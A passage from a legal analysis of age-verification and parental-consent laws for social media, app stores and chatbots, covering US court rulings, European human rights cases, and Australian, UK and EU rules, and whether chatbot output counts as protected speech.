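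Florida's victory would not help a state that listed the subjects a chatbot may not discuss with minors, because the Eleventh Circuit relied on the absence of any such list. A state would have a better chance of intermediate scrutiny if it required a parent's consent for every chatbot account, or switched off a feature for minors, such as memory of past conversations. This gives legislatures an odd incentive to restrict access to every topic rather than to three, since the broader law may face an easier test. Intermediate scrutiny's limit on how much a law may burden speech is supposed to correct for that, but two courts applied the limit differently in the Florida case.

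### Ohio's law survives strict scrutiny

Ohio's law requires a parent's verifiable consent before a child under 16 can open an account on platforms that children are likely to use. A trial judge had blocked the law, but in June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, reversed that decision by two votes to one in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost*. Judges Clay, Batchelder and Ritz each wrote a separate opinion.

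Judge Eric Clay's lead opinion did not adopt the broad reading. According to the legal blog internetcases, he found the law content-based and applied strict scrutiny, but held that it was narrowly tailored to Ohio's compelling interest in protecting children. CBS News' *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids' use of social media restored* reports that he called the consent requirement a "marginal burden" aimed precisely at the problem, which he described as children agreeing, unsupervised, to the terms of platforms that exploit and harm them.

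Clay also held that NetChoice could not assert the rights of young users. He reasoned that its members profit when minors spend more time online, and that this interest conflicts with the minors' welfare. This may help explain why he saw the burden as marginal, even though a 15-year-old whose parents refuse consent can't have an account under the law.

His conclusion is hard to reconcile with *Brown*, in which Justice Scalia objected to making a 17-year-old get a parent's consent before attending a political rally. Clay could answer that attending a rally doesn't require a contract. But if the harm comes from the contract, a state could prohibit the harmful terms, or let minors cancel them, and still let minors keep their accounts. Gerrard raised a similar point in Nebraska, where the state had not explained why existing contract law was inadequate.

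Judge Alice Batchelder agreed with the result, but on the ground that NetChoice had not proved enough for a facial challenge, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To Ask SCOTUS To Block Ohio Parental Consent Law*. She could not tell from the evidence which services the law covered, and she thought some, such as direct messaging, might get less constitutional protection than a curated feed. Judge Kevin Ritz, dissenting, would have let NetChoice assert teenagers' rights and struck down the law. Ohio's win is weak support for the idea that consent laws generally pass strict scrutiny, because the two judges in the majority gave different main reasons.

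### The Texas App Store Accountability Act

Texas's SB 2420 reaches further than the social media laws. App stores must find out every Texan's age category before letting them download an app. Anyone under 18 must link their account to a parent's, and the parent must approve each download and purchase separately. If an app changes materially, the parent must approve it again. Developers must rate every app for one of four age groups. App stores risk penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

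SB 2420 covers almost every kind of app, including chatbot apps. A 16-year-old in Texas needs a parent's approval to install one, whatever she plans to ask it.

A student group and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Apple and Google, sued. Judge Robert Pitman of the Western District of Texas blocked the law in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* on December 23, 2025, nine days before it was to take effect. He compared it to requiring every bookstore to check the age of every customer at the door, and to get a parent's permission before a teenager could come in and again before she could buy a book.

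Pitman applied strict scrutiny because the law exempts some apps by subject and because Texas wanted to shield minors from objectionable speech. Under those exemptions, a teenager could install a college-admissions testing app freely but would need permission to install a newspaper's app. Texas argued that excessive phone use harms children, but it had no evidence that dictionary or weather apps harm them. The state acknowledged at the hearing that it could have limited the law to apps with specific addictive qualities.

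He read *Paxton* narrowly. H.B. 1181 already covered pornographic sites, so minors have a right to receive almost all the additional speech that SB 2420 covered.

The Fifth Circuit let the law take effect on May 28, 2026, by issuing an administrative stay, which briefly suspends a lower court's order to give judges time to consider a request. The two-paragraph order gave no explanation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Lifts Block on Texas Age Requirements for Apps* (2026). A week later, in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026), the same three judges replaced the administrative stay with one lasting the whole appeal and gave their reasons.

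The panel's reasons are the fullest statement of the broad reading so far. The panel thought that SB 2420 might not regulate speech at all, and that at most it regulated commercial speech, meaning speech that proposes a transaction. Courts apply a form of intermediate scrutiny to such speech. An app store is a catalog, and the panel reasoned that even a "free" app has a price, because users provide their data in exchange. Texas therefore needed only a "reasonable fit" between the law and its goal of protecting children's data, safety and privacy. The panel added that if protected speech inside an app were enough to trigger strict scrutiny, any company could escape ordinary commercial rules by including some speech in what it sells.

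That last worry is reasonable for an app that sells shoes and also publishes a blog, but less convincing for the *New York Times* app, where the speech is the product. SB 2420 also stops a minor from getting the app, which goes beyond regulating the store's listings. California's law in *Brown* regulated sales too, and no justice treated it as a rule about commercial speech.

The panel identified a weakness in Pitman's comparison. Some apps ask a child to accept tracking of her location or to give up her right to sue, which a bookstore doesn't do. Parents have good reason to want a say in that. But Texas had not defended the law to Pitman on grounds of data collection, and he noted that outside groups had raised that concern in their briefs. A law about data could also regulate those terms directly, without requiring a parent's approval for an app that collects nothing.

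Only two of the three judges endorsed this reasoning, because Judge Haynes agreed only to the sentence granting the stay. The order uses *Paxton* sparingly, for the wording of the intermediate scrutiny test and for the rule that a state may address one part of a problem at a time. It does not rely on Thomas's argument about partly protected speech, which could hardly apply to a weather app.

### Why unexplained orders settle little

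Both groups of challengers asked the Supreme Court to lift the stay, and the Court refused on July 6, 2026. It gave no reasons in its one-sentence docket entry for *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026), and it also turned down CCIA without comment, according to *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect* (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026).

The justices were deciding whether Texas could enforce SB 2420 during the appeal, not whether the law is constitutional. Some may agree with the Fifth Circuit about commercial speech. Others may think Pitman went too far by blocking enforcement against everyone instead of just the challengers, which was another of the panel's reasons for the stay. Some may have wanted to wait for the hearing the Fifth Circuit had scheduled for early August. A lower court can't tell which of these explanations is right.

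An earlier case from Mississippi shows how misleading such an order can be. H.B. 1126 requires all social media users to verify their age and minors to get a parent's consent. A trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law in June 2025. After the Fifth Circuit let Mississippi enforce it, NetChoice went to the Supreme Court on behalf of sites including Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, according to Howe's SCOTUSblog report, *Group challenges restrictions on children's access to social media*.

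The Court refused to block the Mississippi law, again without giving reasons. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the refusal, but wrote that the law was "likely unconstitutional" under the Court's existing case law. He voted to let it take effect because NetChoice had not shown that the balance of harms was in its favor. Without his concurrence, a reader might easily have assumed from the order that he thought the law was valid.

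Kavanaugh had joined Thomas's majority opinion in *Paxton* less than two months earlier, so at least one justice in that majority did not think the opinion had made general age checks on social media lawful. If the three *Paxton* dissenters agree with him about laws like Mississippi's, one more vote would give the narrow reading a majority. This is a guess about justices who have not ruled on the question, and Kavanaugh referred only to case law "as it currently stands".

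An order can have large practical effects even if it settles little law. While SB 2420 is in force, app stores have to check ages and teenagers have to ask a parent's permission. A later ruling cannot restore the access teenagers lost in the meantime because a parent refused.

### Where the cases stand

| Law | Main requirement | Effect of the rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Florida HB 3 | No accounts under 14 and parental consent at 14 and 15, on platforms with "addictive features" | The Eleventh Circuit let Florida enforce it during the appeal |
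| Louisiana's social media law | Age checks and parental consent | Louisiana cannot enforce it against certain NetChoice members; its appeal is before the Fifth Circuit |
| Nebraska LB 383 | Age checks, and parental consent under 18 | A judge blocked both requirements but left parents' supervision tools in force |
| Mississippi H.B. 1126 | Age checks for all users and parental consent for minors | The Supreme Court let it take effect in 2025 |
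| Texas SB 2420 | Age checks in app stores and parental consent for each download | Texas can enforce it during the appeal |
| Ohio's social media law | Parental consent under 16 | The Sixth Circuit upheld it but delayed its own ruling |

The courts that have sided with the states may still change position. The Eleventh Circuit strengthened its position in October 2026, when it rejected the challenge to Georgia's consent law, but the Fifth Circuit's position is less settled. That same month, the full Fifth Circuit threw out a July panel decision on HB 18, Texas's content-filtering law, and agreed to rehear the case, *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026).

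Ohio's case may reach the Supreme Court first. In early August, the Sixth Circuit refused to reconsider its decision, according to MediaPost's *Court Refuses To Reconsider Ohio Parental Consent Law* (2026). On August 17, in *NetChoice, LLC v. David Yost* (2026), the Sixth Circuit agreed to hold back its ruling while NetChoice asks the Supreme Court to hear the case. If NetChoice files on time, the law stays blocked until the justices act. NetChoice previewed its petition in a filing, arguing that the law restricts "massive quantities" of protected speech, MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026) reported in late October.

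Even if the Court takes the Ohio case, it may not decide how far *Paxton* extends. It could decide only whether NetChoice may assert teenagers' rights, or whether NetChoice proved enough for a facial challenge. It could also agree with Clay that strict scrutiny applies and ask whether he applied it correctly. That would leave the dispute over intermediate scrutiny to the cases from Florida and Texas.

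## How do European courts and other countries' laws strike the balance?

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints against the 46 countries that are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, applies one basic test to almost every restriction on speech. American judges instead start by choosing a level of scrutiny, and that choice often decides the case. The European court usually leaves governments more room to protect children than American courts do.

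### The European test

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and share information and ideas. A government may restrict that freedom if the restriction has a basis in law, pursues an aim that Article 10 lists, and is "necessary in a democratic society". The listed aims include protecting health, morals and other people's rights.

Many cases depend on whether a restriction was necessary, a test that the European Court of Human Rights' *Handyside case* (1976) explains. "Necessary" means less than "indispensable" but more than "useful" or "reasonable". The restriction must meet a pressing social need and be proportionate to its aim, and the government's reasons must be relevant and sufficient. National authorities assess the need first, and the Strasbourg judges allow them some latitude, called the margin of appreciation. The judges found no common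 European view of morals, so they thought national authorities were better placed to decide what protecting morals required.

This test looks more like intermediate scrutiny than strict scrutiny, since a state can win without proving that it chose the least restrictive means. But it doesn't require judges to sort speech into categories first. In Strasbourg, California could have named the protection of health or morals as the aim of its video game law and gone straight to arguing that fining shopkeepers was proportionate. It might still have lost, but the thin research behind the law would probably have hurt its case less.

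### *The Little Red Schoolbook*

Richard Handyside, a London publisher, planned to publish *The Little Red Schoolbook* on April 1, 1971. Two Danish authors had written it for schoolchildren, and it was already on sale in much of Western Europe. The English edition cost 30 pence, and 26 of its 208 pages were about sex, including contraception, homosexuality, abortion and pornography.

Newspapers described the book before publication, and people complained. Police searched Handyside's premises on March 31 and the next day, and seized about 1,200 copies. They missed about 18,800 others, which he sold, some to schools. A magistrate convicted him under a law against publications that tend to "deprave and corrupt" their likely readers, fined him £50 and ordered the destruction of the seized books.

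The English appeal court heard sixteen experts, who disagreed with one another. It praised much of the book, calling the pages on homosexuality compassionate and the information on contraceptives desirable. But it objected to a passage telling readers not to feel ashamed of smoking pot or going to bed with a boyfriend or girlfriend just because their parents might disapprove, and to another suggesting that they might get "some good ideas" from pornography. The court decided that these parts outweighed the good ones and upheld the conviction.

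Handyside then complained to the European Court of Human Rights and lost by thirteen votes to one. The court held that the English judges were entitled to think the book would corrupt readers, because it was aimed at those aged 12 to 18, who might take some sentences as encouragement to do things that were harmful at their age, or even criminal. The court did not decide for itself whether the book would corrupt anyone.

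Handyside pointed out that British shops sold hard-core pornography with little interference, and that most other European countries had let children read his book. A similar inconsistency helped defeat California's video game law, but the Strasbourg judges gave Handyside's arguments little weight. They saw no evidence that the pornography was aimed at children to the same extent, and they thought Britain did not have to allow the book just because other countries did. They also saw no point in allowing sales only to adults, since the book was written for the young.

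The government's best evidence was its response to the revised edition. Handyside toned down most of the sexual passages that the English court had criticized but kept the attacks on adult authority, and prosecutors took no action against it. That made it hard to believe his claim that prosecutors were really punishing his politics, and it suggested that they had restricted no more than they thought necessary.

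Even so, the case for seizing the original was weak. The police missed about 94 percent of the copies, so the seizure protected few children. The English court also had no evidence that children had acted on the passages it disliked. An American court would almost certainly have protected the book because as a whole it had serious value for minors, whereas the Strasbourg court allowed a few passages to outweigh many useful pages.

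*Handyside* is also famous for holding that free expression covers ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". That principle did not help Handyside, but it has helped many later applicants. A British publisher issued the uncensored book in 2014, according to *The Little Red Schoolbook*, an article from the UK human rights charity EachOther.

### Fairy tales with a warning label

In 2013 a Lithuanian public university published *Amber Heart*, six fairy tales by the children's author Neringa Dangvydė Macatė. The tales were meant to teach nine- and ten-year-olds to accept people who looked or lived differently. In one, a prince marries a tailor, and in another a princess marries a shoemaker's daughter.

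After a newspaper article about the book, eight members of parliament wrote to the university, and it recalled the book from bookshops. A state inspectorate then found that the two tales harmed minors because they encouraged "a different concept of marriage" from the one in Lithuania's constitution. The university put the book back on sale a year later, with a label warning that it could harm children under 14. Macatė sued and lost in the Lithuanian courts. She died in 2020, and her mother continued the case in Strasbourg.

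In *Case of Macatė v. Lithuania* (2023), Lithuania argued before the European Court of Human Rights that little was at stake, because it had not banned the book and parents could ignore the age label. It said the parties disagreed only about whether the right age was nine or fourteen, and that the margin of appreciation left that choice to each country.

The judges held that the label restricted speech. By 14, most children have lost interest in fairy tales, so the warning covered nearly everyone the book was written for. Parents would probably trust an official assessment, especially because Lithuania used similar labels for violence, explicit sex and self-harm. The label could also discourage other authors from writing such books.

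The court next examined Lithuania's aims. The government said it wanted to shield children from a passage it called sexually explicit, in which the princess falls asleep with her bride in her arms. The judges could not see how the passage was explicit, and they noted that nobody had used Lithuania's separate provisions on erotic material against the book. The government also claimed that the tales belittled different-sex couples, but the judges found no support for that in the text.

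In 2009 the Lithuanian parliament voted to classify information that "promotes homosexual, bisexual or polygamous relations" as harmful to minors. After international criticism, it replaced those words with the vaguer phrase about marriage before the law took effect. Every known use of the new phrase had concerned gay, bisexual or transgender people. The judges concluded that Lithuania's aim was to keep children from seeing same-sex relationships presented as essentially equivalent to different-sex ones.

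All seventeen judges held that this was not a legitimate aim, according to the European Court of Human Rights' press release *Labelling a book of fairy tales as harmful to children* (2023). They therefore did not consider whether the label was necessary. The Court had upheld the English seizure under the margin of appreciation, but that margin does not extend to a label whose purpose the Convention does not allow.

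Under *Macatė*, a state can still restrict a story with gay characters if something else in it is unsuitable for children. The ruling covers restrictions based "solely on considerations of sexual orientation". One way to test a restriction is to ask whether it would still apply if the couple were a man and a woman and the rest of the story stayed the same. Macatė's lawyers made this comparison when they pointed out that Snow White and her prince kiss, and that Macatė knew of no case in which Lithuania had found such a tale unsuitable for children.

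The same check works for chatbot rules. If a regulator told companies to withhold a story about two princes from 12-year-olds but allowed the same story about a prince and a princess, the rule would have the same defect as Lithuania's law. Making the restriction milder would not fix it, since the judges objected to restrictions of this kind "however limited in their scope and effects". The Convention does not bind private companies directly, but a company that writes its own teen rules could easily make the same mistake with a vague category such as "mature relationships".

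European and American law agree on this point. The Strasbourg judges cited a 2000 ruling by a federal court in Texas. The court struck down a Wichita Falls rule that let 300 library card holders have a book moved out of the children's section. People had used the rule against two picture books about families with same-sex parents, and the judge called it viewpoint discrimination.

### Australia

Australia has no general constitutional right to free speech, although its High Court protects communication about politics and government. Australia's rules on age-restricted material explicitly cover chatbots. Industry associations drafted nine codes, which the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, registered and can enforce. Six of them, including those most relevant to chatbots, took effect on March 9, 2026 (eSafety Commissioner, *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes*,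 2025).

Australia's codes focus on pornography, high-impact violence, and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. They apply to text-based companion chatbots as well as pictures and video. According to the eSafety Commissioner's fact sheet *Age-Restricted Material Codes* (2026), an AI service must check ages if it is "capable of generating age-restricted material without appropriate safeguards". Companies may choose how to check and need not ask for government identification. A company that defies a direction to comply risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

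A chatbot with good enough safeguards therefore doesn't have to check users' ages. AAP's *Crackdown on lawful but awful content to protect kids*, a news agency report, puts ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in this group, while chatbots that advertise sexual conversations must check ages.

The regulator is right that the codes do not stop adults from seeing lawful material, but the cheapest way for a general chatbot to comply may be to refuse such material to everyone. Australian adults would then get only what suits a child. The US Supreme Court objected to that result in *Butler*, although here a company would have chosen it to save money. Age checks would let the company give adults this material, but would reduce users' privacy.

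Some Australian adults have already lost access because Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, blocked users in the country when the codes took effect, according to Biometric Update's *Australia expands age checks to AI chatbots, app stores, porn sites*. The regulator replied that pornography companies had helped to draft the codes.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's Online Safety Act requires services that allow pornography to use "highly effective" age assurance, which includes both checking documents and estimating age. SCL's *Ofcom publishes final guidance on age checks to protect children online* (2025) explains that the method must be highly effective at correctly determining whether a particular user is a child. *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* (2024), from the regulator Ofcom, states the goal that children are "not normally able to encounter" pornography, so Ofcom does not demand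 perfection. The duty began on January 17, 2025, for services that publish their own pornography, and Ofcom's *Age checks to protect children online* (2025) gave pornography services until July 2025 at the latest to comply.

The Act goes beyond sexual material. Ofcom's *Age assurance and children's access* says that platforms children are likely to use may also need age checks for content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A similar law in the United States would raise the disputed question of how far *Paxton* extends.

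Parliament wrote the Act mainly for social media and search engines, so it covers chatbots unevenly. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it talks only to its user, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornographic content. If two chatbots gave a 13-year-old the same dangerous answer about self-harm, the Act might apply only to the one that had searched the web.

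A 2026 law gave ministers the power to close this gap, and they are consulting on how to use it from December 8, 2026, to January 26, 2027. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), companies that fail in their duties could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But the new duties would concern illegal content, such as child sexual abuse images or encouragement of suicide, and would not cover, for example, a chatbot's lawful but unwise dieting advice to a 14-year-old. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), a member of the House of Lords complained that the power did not address harms to children.

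UK ministers plan separate rules for sexual chatbots. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026) proposes to keep under-18s off services that mainly offer sexualized content, and to stop other chatbots from offering children features that enable sexual roleplay. In it, the science secretary, Liz Kendall, wrote that the UK would be the first country to ban sexualized chatbots for under-18s. This overstates how new the ban is, since Australia's codes already required such services to check ages.

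It is not yet clear how the British rule would treat a general chatbot. In June, the UK government referred to features "specifically designed to enable sexually explicit interaction". ChatGPT can write a sexual scene without any feature designed for that, so a rule worded that way might not cover it. CMS, a law firm, reports a related criticism that a ban on mainly sexual or romantic chatbots could leave out companion apps where users create intimate characters themselves.

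One notable court challenge to the Act has failed, though it was not about age checks. In August 2025 the High Court in London rejected a claim by the Wikimedia Foundation, which feared that new regulations would place Wikipedia under the Act's heaviest duties, including a duty to offer identity verification. The judge added that if those duties stopped Wikipedia from operating as it does now, the government would have to justify that as proportionate under Article 10.

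### The European Union

Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act is more general. It requires online platforms that minors can use to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to protect minors' privacy, safety and security. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission recommended age verification for pornography and gambling, and accepted age estimation for some less risky services. It also advised platforms not to turn on built-in AI chatbots for minors by default. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform complies with Article 28.

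Like the British Act, Article 28 fits chatbots poorly. It applies to online platforms, which the Digital Services Act defines as services that store information for their users and spread it to the public. That definition fits a social network with a built-in chatbot better than a standalone chatbot that users talk to privately.

### One product under many laws

A company that sells a chatbot worldwide has reasons to follow the strictest of these laws everywhere. Training and testing the chatbot on one set of teen rules is simpler than doing so on several, and a system that estimates users' ages in Australia can do the same in Canada at little extra cost. Governments also copy each other. The UK plans to use Australia's model for its own ban on social media for under-16s, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026).

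But the company can also vary its rules by country, or leave a market, as Aylo did. Following the strictest law everywhere would sometimes be a bad idea. Hungary passed a law in 2021 against showing minors content that "promotes or represents" homosexuality. A company that applied it worldwide would impose on every teenager the kind of restriction that the Strasbourg court condemned in *Macatė*.

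If an American state enacted these foreign rules itself, several would be in trouble, assuming that courts treat a chatbot's answers as protected speech.

| Rule abroad | Likely American test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks for pornographic chatbots (Australia, UK) | Intermediate scrutiny, where the output is obscene for minors | Valid |
| Age checks or safeguards for high-impact violence (Australia) | Strict scrutiny, as in *Brown* | Invalid |
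| Age checks or safeguards for material encouraging self-harm or disordered eating (Australia) | Strict scrutiny, because the rule depends on the subject | Probably invalid, unless the rule is narrow and the evidence of harm is strong |
| Social media off from midnight to 6 a.m. by default for 16- and 17-year-olds (UK plan) | Intermediate or strict scrutiny, depending on which services are exempt | Uncertain |
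| Warning labels on stories about same-sex couples (Lithuania) | Strict scrutiny, because the rule targets a viewpoint | Invalid |

The British overnight rule has a better chance in court than Virginia's one-hour limit, because the teenagers could change the setting themselves, while in Virginia only a parent could. The outcome for the self-harm rule is the hardest to predict. A state could probably produce better evidence about a chatbot that urges a depressed 14-year-old to stop eating than California had about video games. But the state would have to write the rule so that it did not cover a novel about anorexia, or advice on helping a friend who has it.

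## Do these precedents govern laws on chatbots?

The American outcomes predicted so far depend on courts treating a chatbot's answers as protected speech. If courts don't, a state needs only a rational reason to forbid chatbots from discussing self-harm with teenagers, and *Brown* and *Paxton* hardly matter.

The First Amendment might protect a chatbot's answers because they are the developer's speech, or because users have a right to receive information. Or the answers might be nobody's speech, on the theory that no person chose the words.

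### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of using Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that year. *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (Thayer, 2026) recounts her allegations that Sewell talked to bots posing as licensed therapists and as characters from *Game of Thrones*, became addicted, withdrew to his room and quit the basketball team.

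Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as it protects books, films and games. A judge deciding such a motion assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a valid claim. On May 21, 2025, Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. She was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", according to Courthouse News. She wrote that the company had listed protected media but had not explained how its chatbot resembled them.

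Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, in which Barrett asked whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a company leaves decisions about content to a language model. But Conway also found that the company could assert its users' rights, and that users have a right to receive the chatbots' "speech", according to *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, an Associated Press story published by AM 590 The Answer. These findings are hard to reconcile, because if the output is not speech, it is unclear what users have a right to receive.

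The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. That distinction may outlast the rest of the order. Under it, a claim that the app failed to check ages could go forward even if everything the bot wrote were protected speech. Legal Newsline reported that she dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

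Conway declined to decide the First Amendment question "at this stage", though some accounts made the ruling sound final, including the law firm Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page from FIRE, a free-speech group that supported the company's position, explains that a federal defendant usually can't appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. The Garcia case then settled, so no appeals court reviewed the order, and it does not bind other judges.

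### The case for protection

Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, makes the fullest argument against Conway's doubt. He works for TechFreedom, a US think tank that opposes most regulation of online speech. His argument starts with the rights of users. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court relied on the rights of the American who wanted to read a magazine, not those of its publisher in Beijing. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court would not let a city punish a bookseller for an obscene book he might not have known about, because booksellers who feared punishment would stock fewer lawful books. By the same reasoning, he argues, a state that scares an AI company into withholding speech restricts the company's users.

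*Lamont* is a good precedent for chatbots because the reader's right did not depend on the sender's. It is imperfect, though, because people wrote the propaganda in that case. Barthold answers that a text's power lies in its effect on the reader. Garcia's case supports him on this point, because much of the harm she alleged came from what the words meant to her son.

His other argument is that developers make choices like a newspaper editor's when they select the training data, set the goals of training and decide which topics the model will refuse. In 2024 Google's image generator produced images of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings, and people blamed Google for the opinions they saw in them. In his view, some human choice at any stage is enough.

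This argument is less convincing for a particular answer than for the company's general policy. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to hide something from her parents, the company will usually call the reply a malfunction, so it can hardly claim the reply as its message. A rule requiring a chatbot to praise the president would override the company's editorial choices much more plainly than a rule against output the company itself is trying to prevent.

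A state can't decide for itself whether the First Amendment protects AI output. Minnesota's SF 4114, a 2026 bill, would exclude AI from the free-speech clause of the state constitution, but Barthold points out that this wouldn't change the First Amendment.

### The case against

Thayer, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, expects courts to give chatbots much weaker protection. In a 2017 case, the Supreme Court compared social media to a public square, where people debate their neighbors and petition officials. Thayer argues that a chatbot is more like an interactive search engine, and no more a public square than "a child's diary". He also relies on a footnote in *Moody*, where the Court declined to address feeds that respond only to what users do online. Chatbots mostly respond to prompts, so they may count as tools rather than speakers.

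The diary example works against his side, because the state has no general power to decide what goes into a diary. Legal protection for private reading doesn't depend on a public square either. The Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that a man could keep even obscene films in his own home.

He also argues that people need anonymity less with a chatbot, since no neighbor or employer is there to judge them. But a 17-year-old who asks a chatbot about her sexuality, or an adult who asks about an illegal drug, does so partly because no one else is in the conversation, and may still worry about a data breach or a subpoena.

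His point about prompts is more serious. If a program only returns what the user put in, the company's claim that it is speaking seems weak. A court considered a version of this argument in 2026, in a dispute about social media feeds.

### Is a tailored feed expression?

California's SB 976 prohibits online services from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The term covers feeds that select or rank users' posts using information about the user or the user's device. A minor can still search for posts or ask for a particular creator's work. For now, the ban applies if the company actually knows a user is a minor, but from January 1, 2027, companies must follow state regulations on assessing age.

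A trade group had challenged the whole law. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, said that courts had to look at each company's feed. Some feeds might express a platform's own message, while others might only reflect users' preferences. Meta, TikTok and YouTube then sued separately, with evidence about how their feeds worked.

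In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Judge Edward Davila ruled against all three companies on August 5. Meta's system, for example, predicts how likely a user is to like a post, comment on it or finish a video, and combines these predictions into a score. The companies said that the resulting feed carried a message, roughly that the user would find these posts interesting. Davila replied that nobody at the companies had judged the posts. A feed that shows someone cat videos does not express the company's opinion of cats. He called the feed "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

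The judge distinguished personalized feeds from content moderation. When Meta removes hate speech, it applies written standards that express a moral judgment, and SB 976 leaves it free to do so. The companies said the two processes were inseparable, but the judge found that moderation first decides which posts are eligible and personalization then ranks them.

His reasoning has a weak point, because a tabloid that prints whatever sells best also reflects its readers' tastes, yet it keeps its First Amendment rights. He could answer that a tabloid's editor at least reads the stories, but that makes protection depend on how closely someone looked at the material, which is Barrett's question again. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, objects that the ruling also makes it harder for minors to find lawful content efficiently, though the judge thought the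 search box was enough.

Feeds and chatbots both respond to the user, but the more important point is that a feed ranks existing posts while a chatbot writes new text. A minor denied a ranked feed can still search for the posts. If a law stops a chatbot from explaining an antidepressant's side effects to a 15-year-old, that answer is never written and she cannot search for it, so the search-box argument does not apply to chatbots.

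Companies also train chatbots on written standards about what to refuse and how to treat people, which resemble the community guidelines that Davila considered expressive. Other parts of a chatbot are more like his mirror. For example, a company might use a minor's past conversations to predict which replies will keep her talking, regardless of topic. A law against that use of her data would be close to SB 976. The order therefore supports laws that regulate how chatbots hold attention more than laws that list forbidden subjects.

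Courts can block even a small rule about what appears on the screen. In the 2025 appeal, the Ninth Circuit blocked a provision of SB 976 on hiding "like" counts from children. According to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation*, the court found the provision content-based and thought the state could encourage voluntary filters instead.

The August order is preliminary, and the judge who wrote it noted that more facts could change the result. He later refused to suspend the law during the appeal (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). In September the companies urged the appeals court to block the law (MediaPost, *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations*, 2026).

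### Immunity for other people's words

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides, such as a user's post on a forum. A chatbot composes its replies, so the company has at least helped to create them, and a user's prompt is rarely enough to make the user their author. The immunity may still apply where a chatbot simply reproduces a web page.

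*The Pipe, Not the Posts*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, suggests that the SB 976 order casts doubt on the assumption that when a company loses immunity because the words are its own, it gains First Amendment protection for the same reason. A court could hold a company responsible for its output and still find that the output isn't expressive. That would be a harsh result for generated text, which is much more like writing than a ranking score is.

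Courts will most likely protect most chatbot text through the user's right to receive it, while leaving room to regulate design. If so, the precedents apply, but they treat required notices, bans on access and bans on particular answers very differently. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, and the federal GUARD Act, as introduced in the Senate in October 2025, show how much chatbot laws can differ.

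| | California SB 243 | GUARD Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Companion chatbots, meaning those able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations | Most chatbots that answer open-ended questions, with a special rule for AI companions |
| Checking age | No duty to check; extra duties apply if the company knows the user is a minor | Every user needs an account and must verify their age; typing a birth date is not enough |
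| Minors' access to companions | Allowed | Banned |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | When a reasonable person would be misled; for known minors, also at least every three hours | At the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes |
| Enforcement | An injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Penalties of up to $100,000 per violation |

### Notices and crisis referrals

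The closest precedent for requiring a notice that a chatbot is not human is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which concerned a lawyer's advertisements. The Supreme Court held that a state may require advertisers to include purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome, a test close to rational-basis review.

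Thayer thinks chatbot notices fit comfortably within *Zauderer*. Barthold would confine *Zauderer* to commercial transactions and apply strict scrutiny to notices inside a conversation. He argues that a subscription doesn't turn a chatbot's answers into advertising, just as it doesn't turn a newspaper's opinion columns into advertising. He also questions how many children really think a chatbot is human, and he calls it infantilizing to require an hourly reminder, as a failed Florida bill would have done.

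He is right that a conversation isn't an advertisement. But SB 243's general notice applies only when a reasonable person would otherwise be misled about what they are talking to. That is deception about the service itself, so California should be able to defend the notice. The repeated notices to minors are harder to justify as a way to prevent deception, since a child who read the notice three hours ago probably remembers it.

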